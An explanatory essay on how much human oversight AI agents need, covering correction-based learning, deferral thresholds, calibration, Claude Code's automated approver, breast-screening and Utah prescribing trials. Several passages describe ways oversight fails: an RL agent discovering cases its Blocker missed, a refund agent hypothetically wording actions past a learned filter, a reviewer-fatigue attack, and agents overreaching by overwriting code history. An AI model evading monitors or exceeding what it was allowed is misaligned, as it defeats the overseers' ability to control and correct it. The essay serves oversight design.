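
ThriftyDAgger interrupted people less often than HG-DAgger but needed twice as many human actions. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on a person as the number of takeovers multiplied by the time each takes, including the time to switch attention. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if one switch takes longer than about 38 actions. But the measure leaves out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching, which is often the largest part of the burden.

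When ten people each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. People took slightly fewer actions with ThriftyDAgger, and they found 33 pairs in a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help. With HG-DAgger, they couldn't play because they had to watch the robots constantly.

### What newer work has added

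Recent robotics research has tried to improve the timing of robots' requests for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) gives an example in which a robot using a fixed uncertainty threshold missed a safety violation and later asked for help when it was right. The paper's alternative method uses past takeovers to learn when a person would have stepped in. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot made more progress per alert with a learned rule than with a fixed threshold, although only in offline simulation.

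Other work questions how good the corrections are. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. *ROVE* (2026) warns that a humanoid robot that copies every correction can pick up hesitant or mistaken movements. Both papers therefore use corrections as evidence about what works instead of as perfect examples. A refund agent should treat a clerk's corrections the same way, especially late in the day, when the clerk may be tired.

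A correction is more useful if it applies to many situations. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), a model that reads images and text proposes reasons for each correction, for example that the robot shouldn't tilt a mug while putting it down. With five to eight corrections per task, average progress on real-world tasks rose from 35.1% to 61.0%, and the improvement carried over to new objects and scenes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a version of HG-DAgger in which corrections to several robots train one shared controller. One person's corrections can then improve every robot, though a bad correction can also spread to all of them.

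There is some direct evidence that human effort falls. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a robot system that at first needed more help than an older one called Sirius. After two rounds of retraining, its rate of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. *Learning from Failure* (2026) removes the expert from this stage. Its robots worked out what they should have done by using models trained on videos of people, and their average success rate on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81%.

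For software agents, the expert is now often a larger model. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) trained small coding agents to fix real software bugs. At each turn, either the small model or a larger "teacher" model was picked at random to act, and the teacher was picked less often over time. The small model also learned from what the teacher would have done at every turn. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3% of the test problems, compared with 22.9% after copying only the teacher's successful runs and 23.4% with the best rival method. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 29.8%, 23.4% and 26.2%.

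These gains support the original idea, but they were achieved without human labelling, and a person could hardly write the correct next command for every turn of thousands of sessions. The small models also learn the teacher's mistakes. A shop could still use a stronger model for routine corrections and save the clerk's time for cases that depend on the shop's own policy.

### "Trial without Error"

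Besides teaching the agent to act better, as in the methods above, corrections can train a separate model to do the supervisor's job. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with agents that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. Such an agent normally has to cause a disaster before it can learn to avoid it, and the researchers wanted it to learn without causing any.

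At first, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action, the software substituted a safe one, and the agent lost points. The software saved each situation, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a model, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block in uncertain cases, because a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

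Saunders and colleagues chose one kind of catastrophe for each game that a last-moment action could prevent. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
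| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | Deaths fell from 1 in 200 frames to 1 in 10,000 |

The method failed in Road Runner, where agents can discover that dying at a precise moment lets them repeat the first level, where they score more than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. This looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The result in the table is from this improved version.

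An agent seeking a higher score had in effect searched for cases the Blocker missed. A refund agent rewarded for closing claims quickly might do the same, for example by finding a wording that gets past a model trained on the clerk's refusals.

The Pong Blocker was more robust and worked on agents with different designs, even one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It also had to stay on permanently. Agents that lost points for catastrophes but were not blocked never stopped causing them, because they periodically forgot how bad the outcomes were. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30%.

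Saunders and colleagues also estimated how the human time would grow:

> human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one in 166 observations was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed about 120 catastrophic examples, so training it took roughly four hours of watching. Once an agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Teaching the Blocker the same simple rule with such an agent would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimate was at least a year.

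A safer agent therefore makes its Blocker harder to train. In the earlier example, an agent made two harmful actions in every 1,000. If a Blocker needed 120 harmful examples, the clerk would have to check 60,000 actions, which would take 1,000 hours at a minute each. Saunders and colleagues suggest seeking out catastrophes, perhaps in simulation, and calling on the person only near danger or in unfamiliar situations. The shop could start with old claims known to have gone wrong, but these wouldn't prepare the Blocker for new kinds of mistake.

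### Agents that ask before acting

A correction comes after the agent has chosen badly, while a clarifying question can prevent the bad choice. But an agent may guess instead of asking, or ask needlessly.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They removed or muddled three to five essential facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. With all the facts, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three tries. When the models had to ask for the missing facts, they solved 5% to 39%. On the coding tasks, they solved 67% to 85% with all the facts and less than 10% when they had to ask.

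The best model on the database tasks asked about 61% of the missing facts, and 46% of its questions were irrelevant. When it could only read the task description, without exploring the database, it asked about only 11% of the missing facts. An agent that asks all its questions at the start may therefore miss most of what it needs to know. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which improved both its questions and its success rate.

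Two other experiments show how such training can reduce the number of questions a model asks. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a model to ask about incomplete bug reports before a coding agent started work. They rewarded questions that targeted useful information, that a typical user could answer, and that the report hadn't already answered. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions during simulated customer service. They rewarded each question by how much the answer raised the model's estimated probability of the customer's true goal, and gave zero reward for not asking. The last column below divides the number of questions per task by the gain in success.

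| Work | Who asked | Tasks completed | Questions per task | Questions per extra task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | |
| | GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 39 |
| | Trained small model | 36.8% | 3.0 | 21 |
| Retail and airline service | Nobody | 15.4% | 0 | |
| | Untrained small model | 14.9% | 4.2 | No gain |
| | Same model after training | 17.8% | 1.3 | 54 |

If a person takes two minutes per answer, each extra bug fixed would take about 42 minutes of their time with the trained model and 77 with GPT-5. In customer service, each extra task completed would take nearly two hours, which is hard to justify for an $80 refund. The customer-service gain is also small, at about two of the 115 retail tasks and one or two of the 50 airline tasks. However, the model had trained only on retail tasks, so the airline gain means its questioning carried over to a domain it had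 not trained on.

Extra questions can do harm as well as waste time. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. Even with the full training, only about 37% of the questions asked for something the complete bug report could answer.

Newer models are still poor at asking users for clarification. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examined 609 questions from computer-use agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents changed data before asking in 38.8% of runs where the request was ambiguous. Their rates of unnecessary questions ranged from 2.6% to 17.3% across models.

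In all of these experiments that measured gains, software answered the questions. A real customer may not know the answer, may take a day to reply or may give up. The answers also helped only with the task at hand, unlike those in active learning.

### When the early effort pays off

Learning from corrections takes a lot of human time at first but may take less later. Suppose the clerk spends two hours a day correcting the refund agent, and the time she needs halves every ten days. The gate on the riskiest 5% of actions would instead take 50 minutes a day indefinitely. The corrections take 35 hours in the first 30 days, compared with 25 for the gate, but their total falls below the gate's on about day 46 and never exceeds 40 hours.

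Now suppose a carrier redesigns its tracking page or the shop rewrites its refund policy every 30 days, and the agent has to learn from scratch each time. The clerk then spends 35 hours a month on corrections, and the gate always takes less of the clerk's time. Most changes wouldn't erase everything the agent had learned, so the real result would lie somewhere in between. The agent's own behaviour can change too, as it did in Road Runner.

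The saving also depends on whether a correction applies beyond the case that prompted it. If the clerk corrects a missed signature on one carrier's page and the agent learns only about that page, she'll have to repeat the correction for every other carrier. Before committing the hours, the shop can test this by training the agent on corrections from all carriers except one, then counting how many corrections the agent still needs on that carrier's pages.

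## Deciding which cases need a person

Even an agent that learns well from corrections will still get some cases wrong, and the clerk can't check every case. The shop needs a rule for when the agent should hand a case to the clerk, one that weighs the likely harm from an error against the time a check takes.

### Comparing an error with a check

The standard rule for deciding which cases need a person comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) let such a machine reject a character instead of guessing, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise.

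Suppose the agent has a chance *p* of being wrong about a case, an error costs *L* and a check costs *c*. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If a reviewer who never errs checks the case, the shop pays only *c*. It should therefore send the case to her when:

> p × L > c, or p > c ÷ L

With a $2 check and a $100 error, the threshold is a 2% chance of error.

Real reviewers miss things. If she catches a share *k* of errors, the shop pays for the check and still expects to lose (1 − *k*) × *p* × *L*. Sending the case is now cheaper only when:

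> p × L > c + (1 − k) × p × L, or p > c ÷ (k × L)

If a reviewer has the same 13.6% catch rate as Anthropic's paid testers, the threshold rises from 2% to about 15%. A case with a 10% chance of a $100 error is then not worth sending, because a $2 check would prevent only $1.36 of expected loss. A poor reviewer should therefore get fewer cases, since checks that rarely catch errors waste her time. When the threshold is that high, the shop should probably improve the check or stop the agent from taking such actions at all.

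The shop's earlier list of actions gives very different thresholds, at $1 for a minute of the clerk's time:

| Action | Cost of a check | Harm if wrong | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, 13.6% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit a customer's account | $2 | $80 | 2.5% | 18% |
| Mark a parcel as lost | $2 | $5 | 40% | Never worth a check |
| Email the customer | $0.50 | $10 | 5% | 37% |
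| Send more than $1,000 back to a card | $5 | $1,500 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The agent can also wrongly refuse a refund. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule for two possible answers as two thresholds, between which the system gives no answer. If a wrong refusal costs the shop $40, the agent should pay an $80 claim when it is more than 97.5% sure that the refund is right, refuse when it is less than 5% sure, and ask the clerk in between.

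The first checks prevent the most harm. Suppose the agent's 400 daily claims include 10 with a 50% chance of error, 30 with a 20% chance, 60 with a 5% chance and 300 with a 1% chance. With $2 checks, $80 errors and a perfect reviewer, the shop's choices are:

| Claims sent, most doubtful first | Errors left | Cost of checks | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | $0 | $1,360 | $1,360 |
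| 10 | 12 | $20 | $960 | $980 |
| 40 | 6 | $80 | $480 | $560 |
| 100 | 3 | $200 | $240 | $440 |
| All 400 | 0 | $800 | $0 | $800 |

Among the first ten claims, every two checks prevent an error. Among the last 300, preventing one $80 error takes 100 checks, which cost $200. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same pattern in Chow's analysis, where the errors avoided per extra rejection equal the rejection threshold. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. So if the agent's probabilities are accurate, the shop could forecast its error rate without knowing the right answer to any claim.

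### Learning where the person is weak

A single catch rate treats the clerk as equally good at every kind of case. Learning to defer is a method that also estimates where she is likely to go wrong. If *h* is her chance of getting a case wrong, the shop should send it to her when:

> (p − h) × L > c

When an $80 credit is at stake and a check costs $2, the check is worthwhile only if the clerk's chance of error is at least 2.5 percentage points below the agent's. Suppose one claim depends on a customs form in Portuguese, which the agent misreads 10% of the time and the clerk 12%. Another depends on a blurred photograph of a doorstep, which the agent misjudges 4% of the time and the clerk 0.5%. A rule based only on the agent's doubts would send her the customs form first, but she should check only the photograph, because her error rate there is 3.5 points lower than the agent's.

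Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train one model both to answer cases and to decide which ones to pass to an expert, by adding "defer" to its possible answers. During training, an answered case counts against the model if the answer is wrong, and a deferred case counts against it if the expert was wrong. The model can then concentrate on cases that the expert finds hard. An error count changes in jumps, which makes it impractical to train on, so Mozannar and Sontag devise a smooth substitute and prove that minimising it also leads towards the fewest errors for the model and expert together. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers a choice between several experts, human or model, each with its own cost. The shop could use this to choose between the clerk, a fraud specialist and a larger model.

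The method needs the clerk's own answers to cases whose correct answers the shop already knows, and collecting the clerk's answers takes time. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) reduces the number of answers needed by using active learning to find where the expert makes mistakes.

The clerk's performance also changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert whose performance falls as her workload grows. For a $2 check and a $100 error, the threshold rises from 12% early in a session to 40% after 50 or more prompts, based on the catch rates of Anthropic's testers.

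An attacker could exploit a rule that ignores reviewer fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker who hides a malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the guard sent the reviewer 88% of harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions as cover. When the guard sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100. These results, like those of Turan's other simulations, depend on an assumed fatigue curve.

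### When the system's confidence is wrong

Both rules need a good estimate of *p*. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is wrong in about 2% of the cases where it reports a 2% chance of error. In the headphones case, the three models gave the refund an average 98% chance of being right. The remaining 2% chance of error is just under the 2.5% threshold, so the agent would pay without asking. Learning to defer would fail in the same way, and it could also fail if its estimate of the clerk's ability were wrong.

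*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule doesn't give the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. But an estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 2%, it makes no difference whether the agent puts a claim's chance of error at 5% or 30%.

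If an agent's stated confidence is consistently too high, the shop can correct for it by taking a random sample of past claims, grouping them by stated confidence and counting the errors in each group. If 6% of the claims with a stated 1% chance of error turn out to be wrong, the rule should use 6%.

This correction doesn't help if the agent's confidence scores are as high for its mistakes as for its correct answers. AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 16 agent systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested on audits of patient records scored between 0.56 and 0.71. More accurate systems didn't score higher, so a shop can't assume that a better model will be better at identifying the cases that need a person.

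Some systems also report confidence too coarsely to be useful, because no threshold can separate good cases from bad ones when they have the same score. One system gave only five different values across all its audits, and Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases.

A rule that brings in a person only when something is flagged can also miss failures on longer tasks. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in only 31% of the 95 failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, so such a rule would have left a person out of most of them.

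### How much review a reliability target needs

An organisation may find it easier to set a reliability target than to price each error. READY, the evaluation method that Chatrath and colleagues developed at Scale AI, works out how much human review an agent needs to reach one. One question in the patient-record study was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. When a threshold on the agent's stated confidence decides which answers a clinician reviews, the combined reliability is:

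> reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × clinicians' success rate

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the 750 cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A threshold passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound was above the target. Across the targets tested, 95% of the thresholds passed with the five-point margin and only 46% without it. A company that tunes a threshold on last month's claims without testing it on other claims is likely to overestimate the system's reliability.

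These are four of the results for a 76% target, assuming that clinicians get 90% of reviewed cases right:

| System | Right without help | AUROC | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lowest clinician success rate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | Does not pass |
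| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better. The formula implies that about 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. For every 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, which would take a clinician 16 hours at ten minutes per review.

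GLM-5.2 needed the least review, but its estimate was so close to the target that the lower bound fell to 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system with only five confidence values, passed only by sending every case to a clinician.

The share of cases needing review at a single target is only a rough measure, because a system with few distinct confidence values has few possible thresholds. Two other systems were equally accurate without help, but the one with the better AUROC needed review of 61.9% of its cases and the other 33.9%. The difference arose because the first system's nearest usable threshold gave far more reliability than the target required. The 90% assumption also affects these shares, since it caps the combined reliability at 90%. At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of its cases.

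### An automated approver for routine actions

A handover rule can also send doubtful actions to another model before they reach a person. Claude Code's "auto mode" does this, as described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An action can go through four steps:

1. **Rules pass the safe actions.** Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run at once. So do edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can review and reverse later. Narrow permissions that the user has set still apply, but auto mode ignores those broad enough to allow almost any command.
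2. **A fast filter checks the rest.** A model answers only whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. **A slower check reviews what the filter flags.** The same model looks again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. **Repeated refusals bring in the user.** After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

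The model that checks the actions receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so the agent's explanations can't influence its decision and hidden instructions on a web page don't reach it. But it can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the command doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

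In March 2026 Anthropic reported these error rates:

| Test | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more overreaching actions. Suppose 10 overreaching actions occur among 10,000 harmless ones, and a person spends a minute on each flag. The slower check would save about 810 minutes and miss about one more overreaching action. At $1 a minute for the person's time, the slower check is worthwhile if the missed action would do less than about $800 of harm. This assumes the person would have stopped the action if it had been flagged, which is optimistic.

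The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history to do it. Better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than skipping permission prompts but may be worse than careful manual approval, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

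Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the approver with artificial cases. After changes that included giving the checking model more information about the project, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added rules that the approver should never allow certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation.

### What the comparison of real sessions can show

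In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions of real work, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was lower with auto mode at every severity level tested.

Users or their employers had chosen the mode, so the gap may partly reflect riskier work in one mode. A randomised test would assign sessions to the two modes by chance and count the harm in all of them.

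The sample also included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Suppose each mode had 10 harmful sessions in 10,000. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Nothing shows that this happened, but the published percentages can't rule it out.

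The controlled study with paid testers avoids this problem because people and the approver judged the same commands, but its setting was artificial, a weakness the other study doesn't share. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence for using the approver on routine work, but they don't show how much harm it prevents per 1,000 ordinary sessions.

### One reader or two in breast screening

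The Swedish MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence for using a score to set the level of human involvement. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). MASAI randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening.

In the procedure Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

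A radiologist therefore looked at every examination, and the AI system never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. Earlier studies of the same software had found that 87% to 90% of cancers detected at screening had a score of 10, so the second reading went to the examinations most likely to show cancer.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results after two years of follow-up. The counts of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening but before the next one is due, come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

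| Result | With AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The saving in readings came almost entirely from the handover rule. In this group, 7.2% of examinations had a score of 10, so about 3,800 women got a second reading instead of all 53,043. Both groups discussed nearly 4% of cases in meetings, so the rule didn't just shift work from second readings to meetings.

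The result for interval cancers is less certain. The trial showed, as it aimed to, that AI support led to at most 20% more of them. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's headline about fewer missed cancers therefore overstates this result. Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of what radiologists missed, since some weren't visible at screening. In earlier studies, only about 20% to 30% had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

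Finding more cancers can also lead to needless treatment if some would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind that raises this concern most. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The extra detections probably came from the scores and marks, not from removing second readers. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader did. Removing second readings without other help for radiologists would therefore probably have missed some cancers, but the AI group found about 1.4 more per 1,000 than the control group. The trial tested the whole package, so we can't tell from it how much each part contributed. An organization that used risk scores only to cut checks could expect to save time, but not to catch more errors.

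The radiologists also kept using their own judgement. They had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Most of the radiologists were very experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read mammograms alone. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, so the results may differ in other settings.

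The refund shop could use the same approach to decide between no check, one clerk and two. If each clerk catches a share *k* of the errors that reach her, a second check is worthwhile when:

> p > c ÷ (k × (1 − k) × L)

If checking a $1,500 card refund costs $5 and catches 60% of errors, one check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.6%, and a second is worthwhile when it is above 1.4%. If both clerks rely on the same misleading summary, the second will catch fewer than 60% of the errors the first missed.

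The scores can shift when the software changes. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The share of interval cancers with that score hardly changed. The same cut-off can therefore send different cases to a second reader after an update.

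## Changing the level over time and testing whether review works

Few organisations keep the same level of human involvement permanently. They tend to check a new agent closely, then less closely as it proves reliable, until an update or a new group of customers makes the old evidence less useful. They need a rule for when to reduce or increase human involvement, and a way to find out whether their reviewers catch mistakes.

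### Utah's pilot with Nolla Health

On 5 October 2026, the US state of Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health, a New York start-up, issue first-time prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a medical history and scan their face with the company's app, which scores the acne and picks a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the system can choose from only eight creams and gels. The pilot is for adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

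Physicians do less checking as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | When a physician looks | What can happen first |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Before the prescription goes out | Nothing, if the physician notices the error |
| Next 400 patients | Afterwards, once a week | The patient may use the wrong cream for several days |
| Everyone after that | Once a month, at least 10% of prescriptions | The patient may use it for weeks, and nobody may ever check |

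These figures come from HealthDay. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The size of the final sample probably matters more than its timing, because a 10% sample leaves 90% of prescriptions unreviewed.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must treat enough patients, and the system must also agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). It must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug and has to go to a physician at once. A company that misses a benchmark does not advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

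### What 100 or 500 faultless cases can show

If the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be close to 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 faultless prescriptions it could still be about 0.6%, or six errors a month at 1,000 prescriptions a month. That may be acceptable for a cream that causes dry skin, but not for a potentially fatal drug.

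The 95% benchmark is less strict than requiring a faultless record, but with only 100 cases, chance has a large effect on whether a system passes. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's system agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time in the company's own tests. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would miss the benchmark about 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time.

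How much the hard-stop test shows depends on how many patients should have been stopped. If only ten of the first 100 should have been, a system that misses a quarter of such patients would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The state could get better evidence by running the system on invented patients who don't qualify. If it stopped all 300 out of 300, its miss rate on patients of that kind would probably be below 1%.

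All these limits hold only if physicians notice every error. If they notice half, 500 apparently faultless prescriptions are compatible with an error rate of 1.2%. Physicians may also agree with a wrong prescription because they saw the system's choice first.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, shows how hard it is to interpret agreement. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI proposed and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They also thought that 31% of the cases it passed to them didn't need a physician. Doctronic rated early disagreements by medical risk, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's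 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Such ratings are useful because a missing blood test and a dangerous drug lower the agreement rate equally. But they can't reveal errors that the physician and the AI both made.

A clean record also applies only to the system and patients that produced it. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to offer the service to patients as young as 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Five hundred good prescriptions for adults would be weak evidence of how well the system prescribes for teenagers, so the count should start again for them and for any new model version. Michelle Mello, a health-policy professor at Stanford, has warned that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received, according to TechTarget.

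Utah has changed Doctronic's agreement so that each group of medications needs 250 prescriptions of its own to become eligible for the next stage. Previously, the pilot became eligible after 250 prescriptions in total. If there were five equally common groups, the old rule would have allowed each to advance after 50 prescriptions. Fifty prescriptions without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as almost 6%, compared with 1.2% for 250.

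The last stage gives little new evidence if few patients use the service. Suppose Nolla issues 100 prescriptions a month and one in 200 is wrong. A physician who reads 10% of them would find a wrong one every 20 months on average, but the pilot lasts only 12 months. A problem might come to light sooner because patients have weekly check-ins and Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

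### A procedure for loosening and tightening

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends "graduated autonomy". In its companion report on agents, Bengio and colleagues propose relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable, so that autonomy is earned rather than given by default. Their principle has to cover every kind of agent, so it doesn't set a required error rate or number of cases. Utah's agreements set such thresholds, but only for a few narrow tasks.

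The refund shop could set its own numbers for one type of action at a time. For $80 credits, the procedure might be:

1. **Set a limit.** The break-even error rate for checking these credits is 2.5%, so the shop chooses 1% to leave a margin.
2. **Collect evidence at the stricter level.** The clerk carefully checks 300 credits, spread over several weeks so that they include weekends and every major carrier. If she finds no faults, the shop can loosen. If she finds one, she needs about 475 cases in total to support the same limit, and if she finds two, about 630.
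3. **Test the clerk over the same period.** If she misses half the faults, she needs twice as many clean cases.
4. **Loosen by one step.** The shop moves from approving every credit to reviewing every credit the next day, and only later to a daily sample.
5. **Write down in advance what will restore the stricter level.** Nobody then has to argue about it in the middle of an incident.

The list for the last step might look like this:

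| Event | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| One serious error that nobody can undo | Stops that type of action, then approves every case |
| The sampled error rate rises above 2.5% | Goes back one step |
| A new model version, tool or set of instructions | Tests it on past claims, then restarts the count |
| A new carrier or type of customer | Approves every case in that group only |
| The clerk is away or misses too many test faults | Finds another reviewer or pauses the agent |

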